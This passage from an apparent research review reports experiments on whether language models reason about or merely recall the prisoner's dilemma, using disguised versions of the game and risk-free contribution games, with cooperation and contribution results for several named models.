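Many books and articles discuss the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may repeat training text about the game instead of working out what to do. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models they tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and they suspect that its frequency in training text may be one reason. They also tested the models on less familiar games, such as one in which two players undercut each other's prices.

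Other researchers disguised the game. Piche and colleagues removed its name and called the actions A and B. Some of Zúñiga Bolívar's prompts described a situation such as a trade negotiation, and the resulting strategy was then translated back into the prisoner's dilemma. The share of populations that ended up cooperative was about the same as with direct prompts for three of the four models, but fell from 53% to 45% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The share in which aggressive strategies won rose for all four models, with the largest increase, from 2% to 24%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

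Disguising a game leaves its payoffs unchanged, so a model could still recognise them. Huynh and colleagues' games without risk are a stronger check, because the usual advice to contribute a fair share is wrong in them. Removing the game's name and moral language made little difference to most models, which still contributed. When also told that only their own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk. At 10% risk they still contributed about 20 units each, as a very cautious player might. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly responded to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.
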